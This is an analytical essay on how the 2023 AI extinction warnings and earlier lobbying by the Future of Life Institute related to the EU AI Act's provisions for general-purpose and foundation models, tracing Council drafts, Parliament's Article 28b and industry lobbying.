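# Catastrophic-risk arguments in the making of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

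## The AI Act before 2023 and how the EU negotiates a law

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. The final text has a chapter, absent from the 2021 proposal, on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act places extra duties on companies that make the most capable of them, because it treats those models as a possible source of "systemic risk".

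In between, in 2023, prominent researchers and heads of AI companies warned publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. This was a catastrophic-risk argument, a case for regulating AI because it could cause extreme harm, up to human extinction, even if that harm is uncertain. The timing alone doesn't establish whether such arguments put the new chapter into the law. Other pressures affected the same text in the same months, including ChatGPT's sudden spread, copyright and the complaints of small firms. EU officials had also been arguing over general-purpose AI for more than a year by then.

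### A product-safety law for uses of AI

The European Commission modelled its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys and machinery. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against fixed requirements, declares that it conforms and puts the CE mark on it. The proposal applied this procedure to AI systems and based the strictness of the rules on a system's intended purpose. It sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

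The draft banned a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, stayed legal, but providers first had to meet requirements that included accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Providers could assess their own compliance in most of the listed areas, except for remote biometric identification, which required an outside body. Some other systems had only transparency duties, so that chatbot users, for example, would know they were talking to a machine. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, interprets this estimate as an answer to critics who feared overregulation of a young market.

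This scheme barely covered the makers of general models. Recital 60 listed suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies building AI systems, but recitals explain an EU law without creating duties. According to Kutterer, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for a single task such as classifying images, and expected the builder of a high-risk system to obtain the information it needed from its suppliers.

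A model without any particular purpose does not fit such a law. *A law for foundation models*, a mid-2023 essay on the OECD's AI site, uses the example of a toaster to explain that the product-safety approach works for stable goods with a narrow use. It adds that large general models were still a niche when the Commission prepared the law in 2019 and 2020. According to the essay, a European firm that turned an American model into a recruitment tool would become the responsible provider, answerable for data and design choices it could not inspect and exposed to penalties of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while the maker of the model escaped responsibility. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares applying the Act to such models to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Anyone who read the 2021 draft closely could have made this complaint about fairness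 along the supply chain, whatever their view on whether AI could end humanity.

### Risk, and two ways to argue from catastrophe

Article 3 of the final Act defines risk by two things taken together: how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Product regulators have long thought of risk this way. But the definition leaves room for arguments about catastrophe, because an unlikely harm can be a grave risk if it is severe enough.

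Expected-value reasoning uses that opening directly, weighing a harm by multiplying its probability *p* by its severity *S*. In an invented example, a recruitment tool with a 50% chance of wronging 10,000 applicants has an expected harm of 5,000 people. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 100 million has an expected harm of 100,000, twenty times as much, even if one counts a lost job offer as equal to a death. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a judgement, because there is no frequency data for an event that has never happened. If the estimate changes to one in a million, the expected harm drops to 100 and the recruitment tool becomes the more urgent problem. Critics also point out that if the stakes are set high enough, almost any probability above zero is enough to make the catastrophic risk the priority.

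Precautionary reasoning avoids the multiplication by allowing a government to act against a serious possible harm before there is proof that the harm will occur. The EU treaties name a precautionary principle as a basis for environmental policy. The government still needs a credible reason to think the harm possible. It is hard to settle how credible that reason must be, because people can imagine a great many disasters, and a rule against an imagined one does real harm, including the loss of whatever good the technology would have done.

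The precautionary and expected-value forms of the argument can lead to opposite conclusions. If researchers showed that the chance of catastrophe was real, well measured and tiny, the precautionary case would weaken, while the expected-value case might still hold because of the severity of the harm. If experts' estimates of the probability differed by a factor of a thousand, the expected-value calculation would give no stable result, and the precautionary case would be at its strongest. The second situation is closer to the one politicians faced in 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the resulting rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance.

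EU law also limits the burdens that legislation can impose. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the Act, treats the risk-based approach as a way to keep duties proportionate, and cites the principle that burdens on companies and citizens must be "commensurate with the objective to be achieved". Anyone making a catastrophic-risk argument in Brussels therefore has to justify a particular burden on particular companies, not just show that the outcome would be terrible.

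### Who negotiates an EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes legislation. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend the draft. It becomes law only when both accept the same text. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service, describes the two as acting "on equal footing".

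In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its amendments and later negotiates on its behalf, and the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the file. For the AI Act, the briefing lists the internal market committee, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur and five shadows. Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, later became co-rapporteur. Other committees contribute opinions; Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, drafted one for the legal affairs committee. All members then vote in plenary on a negotiating position, which they did for the AI Act on 14 June 2023.

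In the Council, ministers take the formal decisions and national officials do most of the work. One member state holds the presidency for six months at a time, chairs the meetings and writes the compromise drafts. The introduction to the Slovenian presidency's draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), illustrates this routine. Officials in the telecommunications working party had met eight times since July, 18 governments had sent written comments, and on that basis the presidency rewrote the first seven articles and the related annexes. The presidency therefore has real power over the text, although it has to find wording that the other governments will accept, and a change of presidency can change the direction of the text. Once the governments agree, the Council adopts its position, called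 a "general approach".

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then meet in closed talks, called the trilogue, to agree on a common text. They may reach a political deal before the wording is complete. Kutterer published her analysis in January 2024, a month after the negotiators announced agreement on the AI Act, and had to rely on a leaked draft because no official text was available.

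### General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts, 2021–2022

The Slovenian text brought general-purpose AI into the draft Act as an exemption, through a new Article 52a and recital 70a. These described general-purpose AI systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. According to the recital, such systems had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, and putting one on the market should not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that gave the system a regulated use under its own name would become the provider, while the system's maker would again only have to cooperate.

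France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. In May its officials proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act. Jones (2022) reports in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that their text required developers to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. Kutterer notes that these duties applied only to systems that might serve high-risk purposes, so they still depended on use.

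The Czech presidency followed and finished the Council's position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. The position kept the French idea, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the high-risk rules would not apply directly to general-purpose AI. After a detailed impact assessment, the Commission would specify how they applied in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. Kutterer sees this as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging. She also notes that a provider could escape the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its own terms of use. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

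OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the ministers' vote and after the Czech presidency had circulated its text. Thus neither ChatGPT nor the extinction warnings of 2023 prompted the Council to accept the principle of duties for general-purpose AI. Parliament was still working out its position when both arrived, and it responded with a new Article 28b on "foundation models".

### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

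One lobby group in this early period, the Future of Life Institute, did exist to reduce risks that could destroy humanity. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, founded it in 2014 with money from donors including Elon Musk. It became famous in Europe for its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but it had already commented on the white paper that preceded the AI Act before the Commission published the draft. It opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and had a team of three, including the former diplomat Mark Brakel, according to a late-2022 Politico article relayed by NEWS.am. The institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August 2021, almost four months before the Slovenian exemption.

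The Future of Life Institute campaigned on general-purpose AI during 2022. Tegmark spoke by video link at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March and asked that general-purpose systems at least meet Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). In May the institute held a workshop for parliamentary assistants, shortly before the French proposal became public. In October it published an open letter in which ten civil society organisations argued for duties on the providers of these systems, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

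The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), from March, proposed new articles that would make providers assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and submit to an outside conformity assessment. Surprisingly, it justified them by ordinary harms and by who pays for the checks. It argued that a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it, such as an anti-Muslim bias that small firms might discover only after adopting the system. Checking the model once, at the source, would be cheaper than leaving hundreds of European companies to do it. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from May, repeats this case and adds leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. In arguing for these articles, neither paper comes closer to catastrophe than observing that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model,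 had acquired abilities its makers did not expect, and that larger systems would probably do the same, perhaps including abilities to do risky tasks. In July 2023, after the public warnings, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, opened with the "safety threat from advanced AI systems" and the pioneers who had raised it.

Fear of catastrophe may well explain why the institute was in Brussels, but in 2022 it asked for rules on grounds that a consumer group could have shared, and several bodies with no interest in extinction did share them. At the March hearing Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose producer remains liable even without knowing what buyers will do with it. Tudorache wanted the law to have "as few exclusions as possible". Voss had proposed a version of the institute's definition in his draft opinion.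 On the other side, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) blames years of pressure by technology companies for exemptions covering some of their main products. The early record bears only on the institute's influence, not on the influence of the argument it is best known for.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Three kinds of evidence can connect an argument to a legal text: the order of events, shared wording, and testimony from participants. The French reversal of May 2022 is a good case for testing them, since Jones announced it to the institute's readers under the headline "France backs major FLI position".

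The order of events fits the institute's claim, since its position paper came out nine months before the French text. But by the time the French text appeared, several governments had also commented on the Slovenian article, and parliamentary committees had proposed their own amendments, as the institute's May paper mentions. Dates can rule out an influence much more easily than they can confirm one. The letters of 2023, for example, cannot have influenced the Council's position of December 2022. Where an argument did come before a text, other possible influences usually did too.

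Shared wording looks like more solid evidence, but it can mislead badly. In March 2022 the institute proposed a definition of a general-purpose AI system that it had borrowed almost word for word from the Slovenian recital of the previous November, including the list of example functions. A reader who compared the institute's paper only with later Council drafts could easily conclude that the Council had copied the institute. The French demand for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity matches what Tegmark had asked for in March, but both go back to Article 15 of the Commission's draft. A match is strong evidence when the phrase is unusual and has no earlier common source. Even then, it shows only where the words came from, and the negotiators may have accepted them for different reasons.

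Testimony is the only one of the three that can reveal those reasons. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, told Politico that the institute's people were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, and that they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". His praise carries some weight because he partly disagrees with them, but it is general and does not address the French text. Participants also have interests. A lobbyist gains from claiming a victory, as Jones did, and a politician gains from presenting a borrowed idea as his own. Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest or when opponents in the same negotiation give the same account. This matters especially for the trilogue, where outsiders have little evidence except leaked drafts and what the negotiators choose to say afterwards.

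## The extinction-risk statements of 2023 and the replies of EU politicians

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute's arguments in Brussels had been about biased models and the cost of checking them. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, warned the public of a far larger danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, followed with a one-sentence statement about human extinction. Parliament was settling its position on the AI Act in the same months, and its co-rapporteurs and the President of the Commission responded to the warnings.

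### The pause letter

The institute wrote that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda or automate even the fulfilling jobs, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Many politicians already worried about propaganda and lost jobs, but the debate on the Act had hardly touched on loss of control, the risk that humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

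The institute wanted all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance. The institute also asked legislators for other measures, including a dedicated authority, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

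Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with a pause applying above some threshold. The final Act also uses a computing threshold, but the institute said most researchers agreed on this measure, so the match is poor evidence that legislators took it from the institute.

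When the letter was reported on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatories. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, among them. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. Its list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose work a pause would have interrupted.

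The institute gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, but made a precautionary argument that put the burden of proof on developers. It said they should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the risks are manageable, and that this confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The letter's standard, safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", comes from criminal law, where it protects the accused, but the letter applies it against the developer. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those only rule out "unreasonable safety risk", a much easier standard to meet. A regulator who took the letter literally could hardly have approved any new large model, because on the institute's own account nobody could predict what such a model would do.

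Some signatories had a milder danger in mind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the draft and later chaired part of the work on the Code of Practice, gave his reasons in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He appealed to the precautionary principle but also wanted to weigh every risk by its magnitude and "estimated probability", which is expected-value reasoning, though he gave no figures for either. He replied to the charge of alarmism that nobody could be certain these tools would never be used catastrophically. He denied that the letter predicted that GPT-4 would turn on humanity, and thought the more likely danger was people misusing such systems or not understanding the consequences of their use.

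Researchers whose work the institute had cited were more critical. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that AI could worsen existential risks such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. She also complained that important but less dramatic harms did not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

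### The extinction statement

In its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid, also signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

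The center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, refers to moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views considered acceptable in public.

The signatories gave no probability *p* here either. In expected-value terms, they supplied only the severity *S*, which is everyone's death. They argued by comparison that AI deserves the same treatment as pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already prepare for although nobody can say how likely either is in a given year.

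The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war is weak because it describes no route from AI to extinction. Pandemics have killed millions of people and states keep nuclear weapons ready for use, so a minister can study how either would cause harm. Readers who accept the statement about AI do so largely because of who signed it. The press release also goes further than the statement. Its headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement's "alongside" only places the two on the same list. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, responded to the lack of precedent by saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

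Unlike the pause letter, the statement contains no demand that a legislator could write into law. A company could sign it without committing to anything, and a government that agreed with it could still adopt almost any policy or none.

### Twelve members of Parliament reply

Twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter on 17 April 2023, six weeks before the extinction statement, with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei, Voss et al., 2023). The signatories were writing Parliament's version of the Act: both co-rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs and the rapporteurs for two committee opinions. They came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the European Conservatives and Reformists.

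The members gave their own reasons first. Public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had made them "pause and reflect on our work". The Act covered specific high-risk uses, and they now believed it also needed rules for the development and deployment of powerful general-purpose systems. They then noted the institute's pause letter. They shared "some of the concerns" and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They accepted what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention", but did not take up the demand for a pause.

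The politicians described a much milder danger. They wrote that inaction could widen the gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it", and that companies should make sure to keep control of the systems they were building. They were concerned about loss of control, but they did not mention human extinction.

The members promised to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. Parliament defined a foundation model that year as one trained on broad data, made for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The members also asked von der Leyen and the American president, Joe Biden, to convene a world summit on principles for very powerful AI. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum of EU and American officials, was to prepare the agenda. The members invited other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint.

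It is unclear how far the pause letter caused that promise, because the members had other reasons to make it. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces Parliament's debate on general-purpose AI back to the summer of 2022. By March 2023 the co-rapporteurs were proposing to class systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". A separate set of rules for foundation models could therefore satisfy Voss as well as members whom the institute had alarmed. Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI systems* reports that the committee hoped to reach a common position by 26 April, only nine days after the members' letter. TNW reported that the French,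 Spanish and Italian authorities were already investigating ChatGPT over privacy; Italy had temporarily banned it.

Dragos Tudorache said the pause letter's call, "although unnecessarily alarmist", was "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue", according to Fox News. His comment is useful evidence because he had little reason to flatter people he thought were exaggerating. It suggests that the letter helped to raise the priority of the subject in Parliament. His use of "another" indicates that he had already received other such signals.

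After the extinction statement, his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, was less receptive to such warnings. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*, asked him in early July whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei answered that the risks "are there" and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. When pressed, he said he did not welcome the debate if it distracted from what consumers faced in real life: "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He listed his concerns as discrimination in hiring, mass surveillance with biometric cameras, predictive policing and defamatory deepfakes. Parliament had voted on its position, which covered foundation models, three weeks earlier, so one of its two chief negotiators was defending that text without appealing to catastrophic risk.

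### Von der Leyen repeats the sentence

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the Commission, was the highest-ranking EU politician to take up the warning. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, which set out her plans to Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) told members that they should not underestimate the "very real threats" from AI. She then read out the whole extinction sentence, which she attributed to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She added that the technology was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated and that the time left to guide it was shrinking.

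She offered three "pillars" in response. The first was guardrails, by which she meant the AI Act, and she urged Parliament and Council to adopt it as soon as possible. She did not ask for changes to the text, special duties for the most capable models or a pause. The second was governance, for which she proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The third was innovation. She announced that European start-ups could train models on the EU's supercomputers. She also wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles before it came into force, and cited seven American companies that had already agreed to voluntary rules.

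Of the three, only the panel looks like a response to the extinction sentence. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she took office, and the supercomputer offer would help more companies train models, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that such models could kill everyone. She could use the sentence to justify urgency and to place Europe at the head of a global effort. It may also have made a tier of rules for the most capable models easier to defend in the trilogue, but nothing she said to Parliament shows that.

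### Did extinction talk serve the industry?

On the day the extinction statement came out, the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives talk up a future danger, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control the technology. He contrasts this with the method of American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. The nuclear industry, by contrast, does carry a risk of catastrophe and always played it down.

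Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Executives such as Musk then called for a moratorium, which none of them observed. By September 2023, von der Leyen was repeating the extinction sentence. "A few seconds later" she praised voluntary rules, and a few months after that she pushed for a weaker Act.

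Parts of this account are inaccurate. He writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but the Center for AI Safety published it. They were two of hundreds of signatories, many of whom were academics with no AI product to sell. In the official text of the speech, more than 300 words separate the extinction sentence from the voluntary commitments, and the request to adopt the binding Act comes in between. The commitments were meant as a stopgap until that law applied. Three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on mandatory duties for the most capable models.

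The idea also had advocates in Brussels before any executive took it up there. Corporate Europe Observatory recalls that Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group on AI, had proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence and for AI that people can no longer understand and control. Nobody took him seriously then, less than five years before the trilogue. This partly supports Kayser-Bril, because something other than the quality of the argument must have changed how it was received. Possible causes include the sudden arrival of ChatGPT and the prominence of the new signatories, including executives.

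The conduct of particular people gives better grounds for suspicion. Musk, who signed the call for a pause, started his own AI company, xAI, in the same year, and his foundation had been the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, as PC Gamer notes. Von der Leyen's judgement of such claims came under attack again in November 2025. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that 73 scientists objected to her claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning in 2026 and said she had relied on technology executives' marketing. She had made the claim in a budget speech that May, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*.

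The companies' private requests are a better test than the order of speeches. OpenAI's lobbying started before the public alarm. Using documents obtained through freedom of information requests, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper that said, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." OpenAI also wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. Parliament's text of June 2023 left it out. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category of foundation models, which carried fewer duties.

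Other companies argued along similar lines. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting in which Microsoft wanted the Commission to regulate the risk of applications, "not … the technology". In September Google asked governments to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. A company can hardly maintain that the danger lies only in how customers use its model if it also thinks the model might help to end humanity.

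The pause letter's demands were often the opposite of the companies'. The institute wanted independent outside experts to audit the most powerful systems, while Microsoft wanted the Act's references to independent experts removed. Signing the extinction statement was not linked to a particular position on the law either. Google executives signed it and Meta's leaders did not, but both companies opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training data. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

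The charge is more convincing against the May statement than against the pause letter, because the May statement committed its signatories to nothing. In the month he signed it, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accuses the companies of calling for regulation in public while fiercely resisting any rules for foundation models in private. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the white paper for Perrigo, similarly said that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse when someone proposes to make them the legal minimum.

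Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk gave the companies political access, let them signal virtue through voluntary commitments, and distracted from present harms. The access figures are striking, but talk of extinction is not needed to explain them. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023 up to the autumn, 84 of them with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Industry already had 56% of the corresponding meetings with members of Parliament between 2019 and 2022, and the busiest month in Parliament was March 2023, when the co-rapporteurs proposed duties for general-purpose AI.

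Some technology companies supported voluntary commitments. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, joined the Commission in announcing a voluntary pact for the period before the Act applied, and Kim van Sparrentak, a member of Parliament, recalled that Microsoft staff had pressed her for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments. That meeting took place in March, though, and companies have reasons to prefer voluntary rules regardless of any warnings about extinction.

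Distraction is the hardest effect to check. If the extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, the rules on those harms should have suffered, and some did. In October negotiators agreed in principle to let companies decide that certain systems in high-risk areas posed no significant risk, which more than a hundred civil society organisations called a dangerous loophole. But Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this change to years of direct lobbying on that point, and Benifei had already warned against the distraction in July. Position papers would not show whether present harms lost press coverage or officials' time, so the objection cannot be dismissed altogether.

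Supporters of the letters deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future risks. The Future of Life Institute replied in March that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and pointed to its support for the AI Act as proof. It answered the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Hendrycks also called on governments to deal with immediate risks, such as malicious use, along with future ones in the Center for AI Safety's press release.

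The executives' behaviour also has a more charitable explanation. The institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. Bengio suspected that many people in the companies were hoping for regulation that would "level the playing field", since the less cautious had gained an advantage after ChatGPT. If so, they should have welcomed binding rules for the most advanced models in particular. In October 2023 trilogue negotiators were considering a new tier of such rules, with regular outside checks. Microsoft said that the Act should focus on the most capable models, and argued on that basis that weaker ones should stay exempt. Google asked the negotiators to reject the new tier.

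## The European Parliament's amendments on foundation models

In February 2023 Dragos Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth in the Act. He said data security worried him more than machines with human-like intelligence: "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator." Coulter and Mukherjee report both remarks in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, for which they interviewed four members of Parliament and two other people close to the talks. Four months later Parliament adopted a whole article on the models behind generative AI. Members drafted it in the weeks before and after the pause letter, so comparing the drafts shows what the letter could have changed.

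### From the March proposal to the June vote

Tudorache and Brando Benifei presented their first proposal on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight days before the date on the pause letter. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarised the proposal from a report by the news site Euractiv. The rapporteurs defined a general-purpose AI system as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its provider would have to document the risks it could not mitigate, correct biases in the training data, and accept external audits of the system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output). These duties make up a good part of what Parliament adopted in June, and the pause letter cannot have prompted them.

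A leaked draft of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, turned the proposal into detailed legal text. The members now used the term "foundational model" and gave its provider a separate Article 28b. Researchers at Stanford University had coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 and defined it similarly. When the twelve members sent their open letter three days later, promising rules tailored to foundation models, they already had those rules in draft.

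The political groups then settled the remaining points in 11 days, according to Coulter and Mukherjee, and reached a deal on 27 April. Tudorache said he was "positively surprised on how we converged rather easily". Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, reported heated debate over general-purpose AI in the same talks. Both accounts could be true, since members had argued over the subject for months before the deal.

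The internal market and civil liberties committees approved the text on 11 May "by a large majority", as the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees* (2023). *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023), written by lawyers for Inside Privacy, described the new duties as perhaps the biggest change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The committees' report to the plenary, published by the European Parliament (2023), is dated 22 May. On 14 June the plenary adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's database of legislative procedures. The vote is weak evidence of support for Article 28b in particular, because the package also covered banned practices, high-risk systems and enforcement.

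### What a provider would have had to do

The European Parliament (2024) published the adopted amendments in the EU's Official Journal. Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its size. It covered models sold alone, built into a product, offered as an online service or released under an open-source licence, which lets anyone download and reuse the model. Parliament exempted most other open-source components from the Act but refused that exemption to foundation models. It did not class foundation models as high-risk, so the full requirements for high-risk systems did not apply to them automatically.

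Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a model that writes text and sell online access to it. Its first duty, in point (a), would be to identify, reduce and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, starting before training. It might test whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, ranks job applicants by ethnic origin or makes up claims about an election. It would then record the tests, the corrections and any risk it could not remove.

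Under point (b), the company could train the model only on datasets subject to "appropriate data governance measures", which meant checking whether the sources were suitable and whether they contained biases. Under point (c), it would have to design the model for "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess these through evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing. It would also have to take account of the state of the art, including technical standards, but nobody had yet defined the appropriate levels and the standards did not yet exist.

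Point (d) required the company to build the model so that its consumption of energy and resources could be measured. Once European standards were available, the company would also have to use them to reduce that consumption. Point (e) required it to write technical documentation and clear instructions for the firms building on its model, and paragraph 3 required it to keep the documentation for national authorities for ten years after release. Point (f) required a quality management system, an internal procedure for checking compliance, though Parliament let companies experiment with its form.

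Finally, under point (g), the company would register the model in an EU database. The April draft required the entry to include, among other things, the data sources, the model's capabilities and limitations, test results, training time and the computing power used.

Because this model generates text, paragraph 4 added three duties. The company would have to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, put safeguards in place against generating content that breaks EU law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data.

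The company could then release the model without asking a regulator or outside certifier for approval. Members explained in recital 60h that expertise in checking such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. After release, if a customer built a recruitment tool on the model, the company would have to keep cooperating with that customer for as long as it provided the model as a service, unless it gave the customer enough information to comply alone. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) adds that the company and its customer would probably both count as providers under the Act. Parliament also raised the Act's maximum fine from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €40 million or 7%, whichever is higher.

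Lawyers objected to the approach as well as the burden. According to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, companies would probably have had to withdraw models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 immediately if the May version had been in force. This is likely because a company that had already finished training a model could hardly show that it had managed risks before and throughout development. In Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*, the lawyer Luke Scanlon objected to treating a model as a product at all. He thought the only plausible way forward was to manage risk and regulate the outcomes of use, since more than 150,000 open-source models were available to any developer.

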